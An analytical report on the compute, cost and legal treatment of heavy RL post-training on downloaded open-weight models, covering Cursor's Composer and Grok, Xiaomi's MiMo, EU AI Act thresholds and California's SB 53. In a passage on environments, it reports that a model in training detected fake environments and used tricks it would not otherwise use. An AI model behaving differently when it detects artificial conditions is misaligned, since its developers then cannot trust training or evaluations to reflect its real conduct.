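At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL means nearly 120 trillion tokens of attempts, about four times as many as in Kimi's entire pretraining. The true number could be much lower, because the rule of thumb leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes large when attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

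Cursor may also have measured compute in chip time. If its chips did a third as much arithmetic per hour as Moonshot's in pretraining, Cursor's part would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the total about 1.7 × 10²⁵. I estimate the total for Composer 2.5 at between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At either end of that range, later training used considerably more compute than pretraining.

None of this counts any RL that Moonshot had already done on the checkpoint Cursor started from.

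### From Kimi to Grok

Cursor partnered with SpaceX in April 2026, between the two Composer releases. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, also got the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX chose to buy, and in August Cursor (2026) announced that the acquisition was complete and that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

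In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the model Cursor was training from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would use ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and handle tasks beyond coding. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, and the higher estimate of Composer 2.5's compute is right, the new model would use between 4 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

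Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor's new model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs. At 35% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, so a tenfold increase is at least plausible.

This model is almost certainly Grok 4.5, released in July. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes it as the company's first model trained with SpaceXAI, a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model that the companies trained further on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The timing also fits, since Cursor had promised its from-scratch model within weeks of the June event.

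Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, compared with 56.1% for Composer 2.5, but the leaked code raised Grok's score by an unknown amount. According to Axios' *Scoop*, SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest.

Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) credits a longer supplemental training run, new fine-tuning examples written by Grok 4.5, and RL on a wide range of tasks. The model scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, up from 56 for Grok 4.5. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Cursor and its new owner were briefly close to the public frontier across many fields, but they were using their own base model.

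Grok 4.7, released in September, has a new, larger base. In July, Cursor had promised to keep releasing models of Composer's size and said a new version was "coming soon". By November, the models menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok and no longer listed Composer, which may reflect a change of plan or just of marketing.

### Did Cursor reach the limit of its imported base?

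Cursor seems to have moved to training from scratch while Kimi could still be improved. Between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, both built on Kimi, Cursor's own training compute roughly doubled, and its scores rose by 11 points on CursorBench, nearly 8 on Terminal-Bench and 6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Better tasks and methods contributed, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the extra compute, but a model at its limit would not have improved this much.

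Cursor's stated reason for the partnership was also a shortage of compute, not a problem with Kimi. The simplest explanation for dropping an imported base is that it saves very little once a developer has enough chips. Kimi accounted for 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, but it would account for only about 1.5% of a project of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To save that 1.5%, Cursor would have had to accept someone else's choice of model size, design and pretraining data, and use the rest of the compute on a model with only 32 billion active parameters.

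There is still some evidence that the base mattered, besides Cursor's suspicion that Composer 2 was smaller than its rivals. SpaceXAI moved to a larger base for Grok 4.7 only weeks after Grok 4.6, even though later training had just raised Grok's scores considerably. But each new Grok also had more or better later training, so the two effects can't be separated from the scores alone. A tenfold larger RL run on Kimi K2.5 would settle the matter, but Cursor has not reported one.

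Cursor still trailed on Terminal-Bench, its weakest benchmark, when it used a larger base of its own. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 scores about 38% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Composer 2.5 had trailed the leader on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the imported base was probably not the only reason for Composer's gap.

A new developer in a haven could download the same Kimi weights but would lack Cursor's users and product, which may be the more worrying difference. Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to The Decoder, and it used their interactions as a reward signal, sometimes updating Composer several times a day. It also had a popular product to build training environments around.

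### K2 Think and INTELLECT-3

Two other projects used less compute and covered a wider range of subjects. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a model unrelated to Kimi K2. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned it on long worked solutions, and then ran RL on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, science and other fields.

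K2 Think's developers reported that it scored 81% on AIME 2025, a math competition. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month earlier, had scored about 95%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K2 Think scored 71% and GPT-5 about 86%. K2 Think's results are impressive for a model with 32 billion parameters, but they are not frontier-level in math or science.

The mathematics score also slightly overstates the trained model's own ability. In K2 Think's full system, a second model drafts a plan for each problem, and the system then generates three answers and picks the best. Without these additions, the trained model scored about 78%. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that the developers had compared the full system with single answers from other models. They also found that about half the problems in another mathematics benchmark used to test K2 Think were in its training data.

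INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect released in November 2025, is a cleaner comparison. Prime Intellect started from the Chinese company Z.ai's base model for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Z.ai had already released its own post-trained version of that base, so we can compare the results of different post-training on the same pretrained model.

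On AIME 2025, INTELLECT-3 scored 88%, compared with 82% for Z.ai's version and 95% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same month. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 74%, 73% and 92%. Prime Intellect therefore closed nearly half the gap between Z.ai's version and Gemini 3 Pro in competition mathematics, but almost none of it in science questions, which depend much more on what a model learned in pretraining. A larger RL run might have done better, but the results are consistent with post-training improving reasoning more easily than it adds knowledge.

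The Abu Dhabi university has since stopped relying on an imported base too. In January 2026, it released K2 Think V2, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model it pretrained itself. It promoted the new model as sovereign, meaning that the university controlled every stage from the pretraining data onwards. A government that wants this independence has a reason to pay for pretraining even if a downloaded base would give it a more capable model.

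## What would a haven need to import, and what would the run cost?

A haven that builds on someone else's model needs five things: the model's weights, many chips and the electricity to run them, tasks with working environments and graders, engineers who can run RL on a large scale, and enough chips to serve customers afterwards. The weights can be free and can be downloaded in under an hour. Most of the money goes on chips, including those used for unpublished experiments.

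### Which weights can a newcomer download?

The strongest open-weight model of late 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3 with more RL on coding, 3D design, financial research and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). When it came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Open models are usually further behind. By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January.

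DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is much cheaper to train and run. Its new design uses only 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the model beats the company's earlier flagship, V4-Pro.

| Download | Total parameters | Active parameters | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | finished model |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | finished model |
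| DeepSeek V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion | base model |

Downloading the files is trivial. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and a 10-gigabit connection could transfer that in about 20 minutes.

### A base model or a finished one?

The download page for DeepSeek's V4 models offers a true base checkpoint, V4-Flash-Base. The sources for the two newer models in the table mention only finished versions. TechNode mentions K3.1 Pro, and vLLM's serving guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists two versions. This doesn't prove that no base exists, since a serving guide has little reason to list one.

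A finished model comes with a lot of RL that a newcomer doesn't have to run, but it can be harder to train further. RL depends on differences between the model's attempts at a task, and earlier RL may have made those attempts more alike. Continued pretraining on raw text also tends to weaken the behaviors that make a finished model useful, so the newcomer may have to repeat some of the post-training.

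Published weights may also be rounded to a lower precision than the developer used in training. K3's 1.56 terabytes come to about 4.5 bits per parameter, far fewer than developers normally keep during training. When Xiaomi began RL on its MiMo models, it carried over the full-precision weights and part of the optimizer's internal state from the previous stage, to keep low-precision training stable. A download like K3's includes neither. Cursor's success with Kimi K2.5 suggests that a developer can manage without them, unless Moonshot gave Cursor more than the public files.

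Developers, at least, can still improve their own finished models a good deal. Five weeks after launching V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek released new weights for the same architecture. vLLM reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek may have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, which an outsider couldn't do.

A developer can also weaken a model on purpose before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. General benchmark scores might not reveal this gap, so a newcomer would have to test for it.

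### What the licences require

The October version of V4.1-Flash is released under the MIT licence, according to DeepSeek's download page. That licence lets anyone modify and sell the model and requires little more than including the copyright notice.

Kimi K3's licence also allows fine-tuning, derivative models and sale, but Moonshot AI added two conditions for larger businesses. A company that sells direct access to a model, for example through an API, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Its affiliates' revenue counts too, so an offshoot of a large state-owned group could exceed the limit on its first day. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

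The requirement for an agreement doesn't cover products that build the model into their own features, as Cursor does, and neither condition applies to purely internal use. A government or company in a haven could therefore train on K3 and use the result internally without asking permission. Moonshot's earlier K2 licence had only the display rule, so the terms have become stricter and may tighten again with the next model.

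Governments could also restrict the supply. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the reaction was overblown because the proposal provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. But they also reported the view that the government could later use it to control such releases. Copies already downloaded would keep working either way.

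### Closed weights

A haven could instead try to license a closed model, but the usual commercial arrangement wouldn't give it the weights. In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, for example, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI updates the model (Patel and AJ, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). OpenAI keeps the weights and can see the job and stop it. A licence to hold the weights abroad would require much more trust from the developer, and probably from its government.

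Theft is another risk. Stolen weights could give a haven a better starting point than any model it could download, but the thief would have trouble openly selling the resulting model in the country the weights came from. A developer could also train its model on a stronger model's outputs without having that model's weights.

### Where an RL run has to happen

An RL run generates rollouts, runs the environments they take place in, and updates the weights. Each of these tasks needs different machines.

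Generating rollouts is the same work as serving a model to customers. Each copy of the model runs on a fairly small group of chips, and the groups don't need to exchange data with one another, so they can be in different countries and use different generations of chip.

The environments mostly run on ordinary servers without AI chips, as Patel and AJ point out. Cursor gives each coding environment its own virtual machine with a browser. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second at busy times.

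Updating the weights is the demanding part because thousands of chips work on the same update and constantly exchange intermediate results. A slow connection would leave them all idle, so they need very fast links, which in practice means housing them at one site.

Composer 2's training job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary servers in four. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts in the United States and Europe. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that one cluster did all the weight updates because very large single clusters are hard to find on the market. He counted four clusters, which could still fit into three regions. When few people were using Composer 1.5, Cursor also borrowed some of the chips that served it.

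Distant clusters need a fresh copy of the model after every step, and Cursor's full model was about a terabyte. Sending all of it every five minutes would take a steady 27 gigabits per second. But one RL step changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent just the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes. Each cluster downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage and rebuilt the model. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks gave a rougher estimate that an update is perhaps 20 times smaller than the model, or about 50 gigabytes. Even that would need only 1.3 gigabits per second, which a commercial connection can easily handle.

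The drawback of the distance is that some rollouts come from a model that is already a few updates old. Cursor limited this by loading new weights in the middle of an attempt. Dzhulgakov estimated that the loss from not waiting is a few percent, whereas half of the chips would sit idle if the two sides took turns.

The share of the work that must stay in the linked cluster depends on how efficient the rest is. Cassano's ideal is one chip generating rollouts for every three updating weights, which matches the usual rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. Xiaomi's Pro run was far from this ratio. Rollouts made up 43.8% of its cost, weight updates 43.5%, and grading the rest. A haven with one good cluster could therefore rent chips in other countries for the rollouts and grading, which are more than half the cost of a run like Xiaomi's. It could also do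 the updates in a rented cluster abroad and supply the rollouts itself.

### Pricing the run

Cursor's own part of Composer 2.5 makes a reasonable target. On the higher estimate, it took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40% of its peak:

3.3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 23 million GPU-hours

Finishing the run in 90 days (2,160 hours) would take about 10,600 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $46 million.

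A speed of 40% is good even for pretraining, and RL is usually much slower. The table repeats the calculation at 10%, then for two bigger runs. The first trains Kimi K3.1 Pro on as many tokens as Cursor used to train Kimi K2.5, which costs over three times as much because K3.1 Pro uses over three times as many parameters for each token. The second uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower estimate for the model that Cursor later trained from scratch with SpaceXAI.

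| Run | Share of peak speed | GPU-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 | 40% | 23 million | 10,600 | $46 million |
| | 10% | 92 million | 42,400 | $183 million |
| As many tokens on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 40% | 74 million | 34,000 | $150 million |
| | 10% | 300 million | 138,000 | $600 million |
| Frontier scale, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40% | 280 million | 129,000 | $560 million |
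| | 10% | 1.1 billion | 514,000 | $2.2 billion |

Newer chips would reduce the numbers in the fourth column but cost more per hour. Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300s, using low-precision arithmetic that they handle much faster.

For Composer 2.5 itself, the $46 million estimate is more plausible than the $183 million one, because Cursor's 85% figure may be a share of chip time. Pretraining Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 4.1 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. If that was 15% of the total chip time, Cursor's 85% was again about 23 million GPU-hours, regardless of how slowly its chips ran.

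Xiaomi's figures are a useful check on how slow RL can be. Its Pro model has 42 billion active parameters and trained for 30 steps of about 3.2 billion tokens each:

8 × 42 billion × 96 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

The run cost $2.6 million, which would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours at $2 each. That implies about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip, or under 1% of an H100's peak. The result is almost exactly the same for the smaller Flash model. The true speed was probably higher, because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation in a run like this. Xiaomi may also have paid more than $2 an hour, which would mean fewer GPU-hours and a higher speed per chip.

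Even so, it is a reason not to plan around 40%. At Xiaomi's apparent speed, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 600,000 H100s for 90 days. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, so either its system was far more efficient than Xiaomi's or the run took fewer FLOP than the higher estimate.

### Could a newcomer do it for $3 million?

Xiaomi appears to have paid little for the performance it got. In Xiaomi's own tests, the finished Pro model scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat both on a test of office automation. It was well behind on other tests, scoring 34.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 49 for Opus 5, and stronger closed models were already available when Xiaomi published.

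But the $2.6 million paid for only part of the improvement. Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 19 on DeepSWE, and the new one already scored 58.4 when RL began, so most of the gain came before RL, much of it probably from midtraining. After RL, Xiaomi also had the model learn from several specialised teacher models. A newcomer would have to pay for equivalent training before and after RL, or find a downloadable model that has already had it.

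If the downloaded model is as good as K3.1 Pro, a few million dollars of RL might improve it noticeably in one field. The larger sums in the table are for a developer that wants to improve on its base model as much as Cursor did.

### Tasks and environments

Even a small set of good tasks takes a lot of work to assemble. Patel and AJ describe an RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen 3 that used fewer than 4,000 questions. Each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable by it, so finding them took extensive filtering and many trial runs. Laboratories also hire scientists with doctorates, through firms such as Mercor and Scale AI, to write questions and scoring criteria.

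Agent tasks also require software. For office work, Xiaomi built local imitations of business applications, because real ones have usage limits and are hard to reset to a fixed starting state. Agents filled them with files and records, checked that names, dates and totals matched across documents, and then wrote tasks with pass-or-fail criteria. This produced thousands of office environments. For many coding tasks, Xiaomi ran the tests eight times to remove any that passed or failed by chance.

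Imitations can also be too crude. Cassano said the model sometimes detected that it was in a fake environment and used tricks it wouldn't otherwise use. Cursor responded by running a copy of its real product's servers during training, which a newcomer without a product can't do.

A newcomer could start with Xiaomi's published environments and RL software, but few developers disclose what they pay for the rest. An allowance of $50 million for a broad set of tasks is a guess, and a developer interested only in coding could spend far less.

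### Engineers

Patel and AJ say that RL requires much larger engineering teams than pretraining. Even Cursor didn't have enough people to build its own system for generating rollouts, so it hired Fireworks. Dzhulgakov spent several months working largely on Cursor's training run.

The failures Xiaomi reported show why experience matters. In one run, the component that sends tokens to the model's experts drifted during training. Within 20 steps, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. The engineers traced the problem by restoring that component's original weights, then kept it frozen for the final run. They also dealt with faulty GPU memory, a grader that became unreachable, and a group of chips that ran out of memory when it received 30 times its normal load.

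Some mistakes are much harder to guess. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor reports that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made training collapse after about a hundred steps.

A newcomer can now read about these problems instead of discovering them, and AI coding agents can do more of the routine work. The newcomer would still need people who can recognise a new failure before it wastes a week of computing on 10,000 chips. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is small compared with the price of the chips, but a small country may struggle to attract a hundred people with this experience, whatever it pays.

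### Failed experiments and the full bill

The bill also has to cover experiments and failed runs. Final runs took only 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax, the highest share among the three companies Denain and Wu examined. MiniMax was also working on other products, so copying a single recipe would probably take less additional compute, relative to the final run, than that share suggests.

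At that ratio, total compute would cost about $200 million for the $46 million run and about $810 million for the $183 million run. Adding $50 million for engineers and $50 million for tasks brings the totals to roughly $300 million and $900 million. At frontier scale, the same ratio gives between $2.5 billion and $10 billion for compute alone.

A wealthy government or a large technology company could easily afford the smaller totals, but an ordinary start-up in a tax haven would need investors on the scale of Cursor's.

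### Serving the finished model

Holding a model the size of K3 in memory takes at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and more to leave room for users' conversations. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at about a byte per parameter, would barely fit on a standard server with eight H100s. One copy is therefore cheap, and the cost depends almost entirely on the number of users.

After training, the same chips can serve the model. At 10% of peak speed, 10,600 H100s running K3.1 Pro could generate about 5 million tokens per second. Ignoring the compute needed to process input text, that would give more than 4 million people 100,000 tokens a day each. The chips needn't be Nvidia's, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for serving K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. Using Huawei's systems for rollouts would be harder, because RL is sensitive to small numerical differences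 between machines.

A developer could also rent computing capacity close to its customers to serve the model. Serving is the easiest part to move out of the haven, though the customers' governments could then regulate it more easily.

### Which states have enough chips?

If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the 10,600-chip run needs about 15 megawatts and the 42,400-chip run about 60. The frontier-scale run needs 180 megawatts at the higher speed and 720 at the lower one.

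The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best placed of the likely candidates. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent. One GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so each allocation equals around 88,000 H100s, about 5% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Either allocation could finish the 92-million-hour run in six or seven weeks. The frontier-scale run would take more than four months at 40% of peak speed and about 17 months at 10%.

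Both countries plan much more. OpenAI, G42 and their partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. A full gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, enough for every run in the table within 90 days. However, hosting the site doesn't guarantee that the UAE can decide what runs there, because OpenAI and other American companies expect to use much of the capacity and American export controls give the US government some control over the chips.

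Singapore had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, and its government planned to add at least 300 megawatts. The 60-megawatt run would need about 4% of the existing capacity. Most of Singapore's data centres house ordinary cloud services rather than linked clusters of AI chips, so that total overstates what is ready for training. Land and power are scarce there, but a run of this size would fit within the planned expansion.

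A very small state would have much less computing of its own, as Luxembourg shows. Its EU membership makes it an unlikely haven, but it is rich and has invested in computing. Its national supercomputer, MeluXina, has 800 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to about 250 H100s. The cheapest run in the table would take more than ten years on them. A state of that size would have to buy thousands of chips or rent them abroad, and if it rented them all, it would provide little more than a place to register the company.

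## Do laws and proposed agreements count heavy post-training as frontier training?

The EU's rules count heavy post-training as frontier training. Laws in California and New York also count RL towards a model's training compute, but their threshold is ten times the EU's, and they may not cover a developer that did only part of the training.

Suppose a developer in a haven downloads a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, roughly what Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 by the higher estimate. Training the finished model took 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, about 85% of it in the haven.

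### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

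The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, leave little doubt that RL compute belongs in the total. One recital, quoted in a consultation document that Open Future (2025) published, lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods. Another includes in the total the compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

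Under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute that went into them. It must also count the compute used to generate any non-public training data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but rollouts are text that a model generates for its own training, so the same rule should apply. Low-precision arithmetic counts in full, so Cursor's use of it on newer chips wouldn't lower its total.

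The guidelines leave out compute for safety evaluations, for experiments that only inform the engineers, and for training a reward model. They probably do count the compute used to run a reward model during RL. The most important exclusion for a newcomer concerns distillation. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger model, even if most of its own model's ability came from that model.

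Developers may estimate their compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that speed they achieved. An RL run usually achieves a smaller share than a pretraining run, so it counts for less compute when it occupies the same chips for the same time.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who trains an existing model further doesn't automatically become its provider. The European Commission requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses compute as an indicator of one:

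compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For a base of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The haven's developer added more than 16 times that, so it would be the provider of the modified model.

If a developer doesn't know how much compute its base model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. In the example, this fallback limit is 60 times lower than the real one, so the developer has a good reason to estimate the base's compute, which it can often do from published parameter and token counts.

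For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. It is unclear whether this includes rollouts. The answer doesn't matter in the example, because the weight updates alone would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the added training were all RL.

The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold when it published the guidelines in July 2025, and it described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Seven months later, Cursor released Composer 1.5, whose post-training reportedly used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

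A developer that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has fairly light duties if the modified model doesn't have systemic risk. It has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for its own part of the work. The European Commission's FAQ presents this limit as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive regulation.

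### Where the one-third rule can fail

RL can improve a model a great deal while using far less than a third of its base's compute. Xiaomi's RL run on MiMo-V2.6 Pro raised the model's DeepSWE score by 14 points with only about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. A new developer that did the same to a downloaded model would be far below the one-third limit. The Commission could still decide that the change in capabilities was significant, since the compute figure is only an indicator, but the developer would have little reason to expect this.

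Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines don't say whether several smaller modifications add up. It advises developers to keep a running total. The problem is harder when the modifications come from different companies. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, a base of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would grow to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The model would then be over the systemic-risk threshold, although no company had passed the one-third limit.

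It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the limit. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider is, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick therefore suggests that providers demand reports and audit rights in their contracts, but this does little to help a company that has put its weights online for anyone to download.

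Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule never applies to the original developer. The Commission treats a company's model as the same model however much RL the company runs on it. The compute therefore keeps accumulating, and the company's duties continue for the model's lifetime.

### Would the example count as a systemic risk?

An awkward case arises when a newcomer starts with a base model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and further training takes the total above that threshold. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, an earlier draft of the guidelines explicitly covered this case. Under that draft, the newcomer could take on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could be expected to know, that the combined compute exceeded the threshold.

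The final guidelines' section on modifiers mentions only base models that already have systemic risk. However, an annex says that the compute behind imported weights counts towards the new model's total, and the Act's presumption applies to any general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Together these should cover the example, at 3.9 × 10²⁵. It would be covered even on the lower estimate for Composer 2.5, 1.7 × 10²⁵. But the developer could dispute this, especially since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

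The provider of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a large RL run on an imported base could therefore have to report it before the run starts. The developer also has to test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

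A provider can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a haven whose model was a year behind might win this argument even if its total training compute was well above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

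*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum fine would be €15 million, which is substantial compared with the $46 million cost of the cheapest run priced earlier. The Commission's AI Office intends to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

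### The dispute over 10²⁵

European governments have mostly complained that the threshold is too low. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, without reopening the law.

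The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The Commission still had not committed to a change.

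Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare many ordinary models, but it wouldn't solve the problem of heavy post-training, because it would also take the example, at 3.9 × 10²⁵, out of the presumption. The newcomer would still be a provider under the one-third rule and have to document its work, but it would have no automatic duty to assess systemic risks. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to rely more on designating models by their capabilities, so neglecting the criteria for designation seems like a mistake.

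### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The example, at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well below the threshold.

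A larger base makes the law harder to interpret. Suppose a newcomer adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a base trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result should be a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

On the more natural reading, this means the person's own compute. The newcomer used only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the base model's developer used 9 × 10²⁵, so neither is a frontier developer. Nobody would then have a frontier developer's duties for the resulting frontier model.

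The other reading relies on the definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from the original training run and from any changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If compute is counted the same way for the developer, the base model's compute is included in the newcomer's total and the newcomer is covered. This reading fits the law's purpose better, but it gives the words "has used" very little meaning. A court could accept either reading, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law would have a respectable argument that it isn't covered.

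If the newcomer's post-training run is large enough, it passes the threshold by itself and there is no ambiguity. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on as many tokens as Cursor used for Composer 2.5 would take about 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold, but the newcomer could stay below it by using about a tenth fewer tokens.

A frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model that states, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. It also has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The more demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A new company in a haven would probably earn far less than that, unless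 it belonged to a large group.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The law requires it to consider whether developers can find out in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check this. The department could also recommend that the law specify whether inherited compute counts towards the developer's total.

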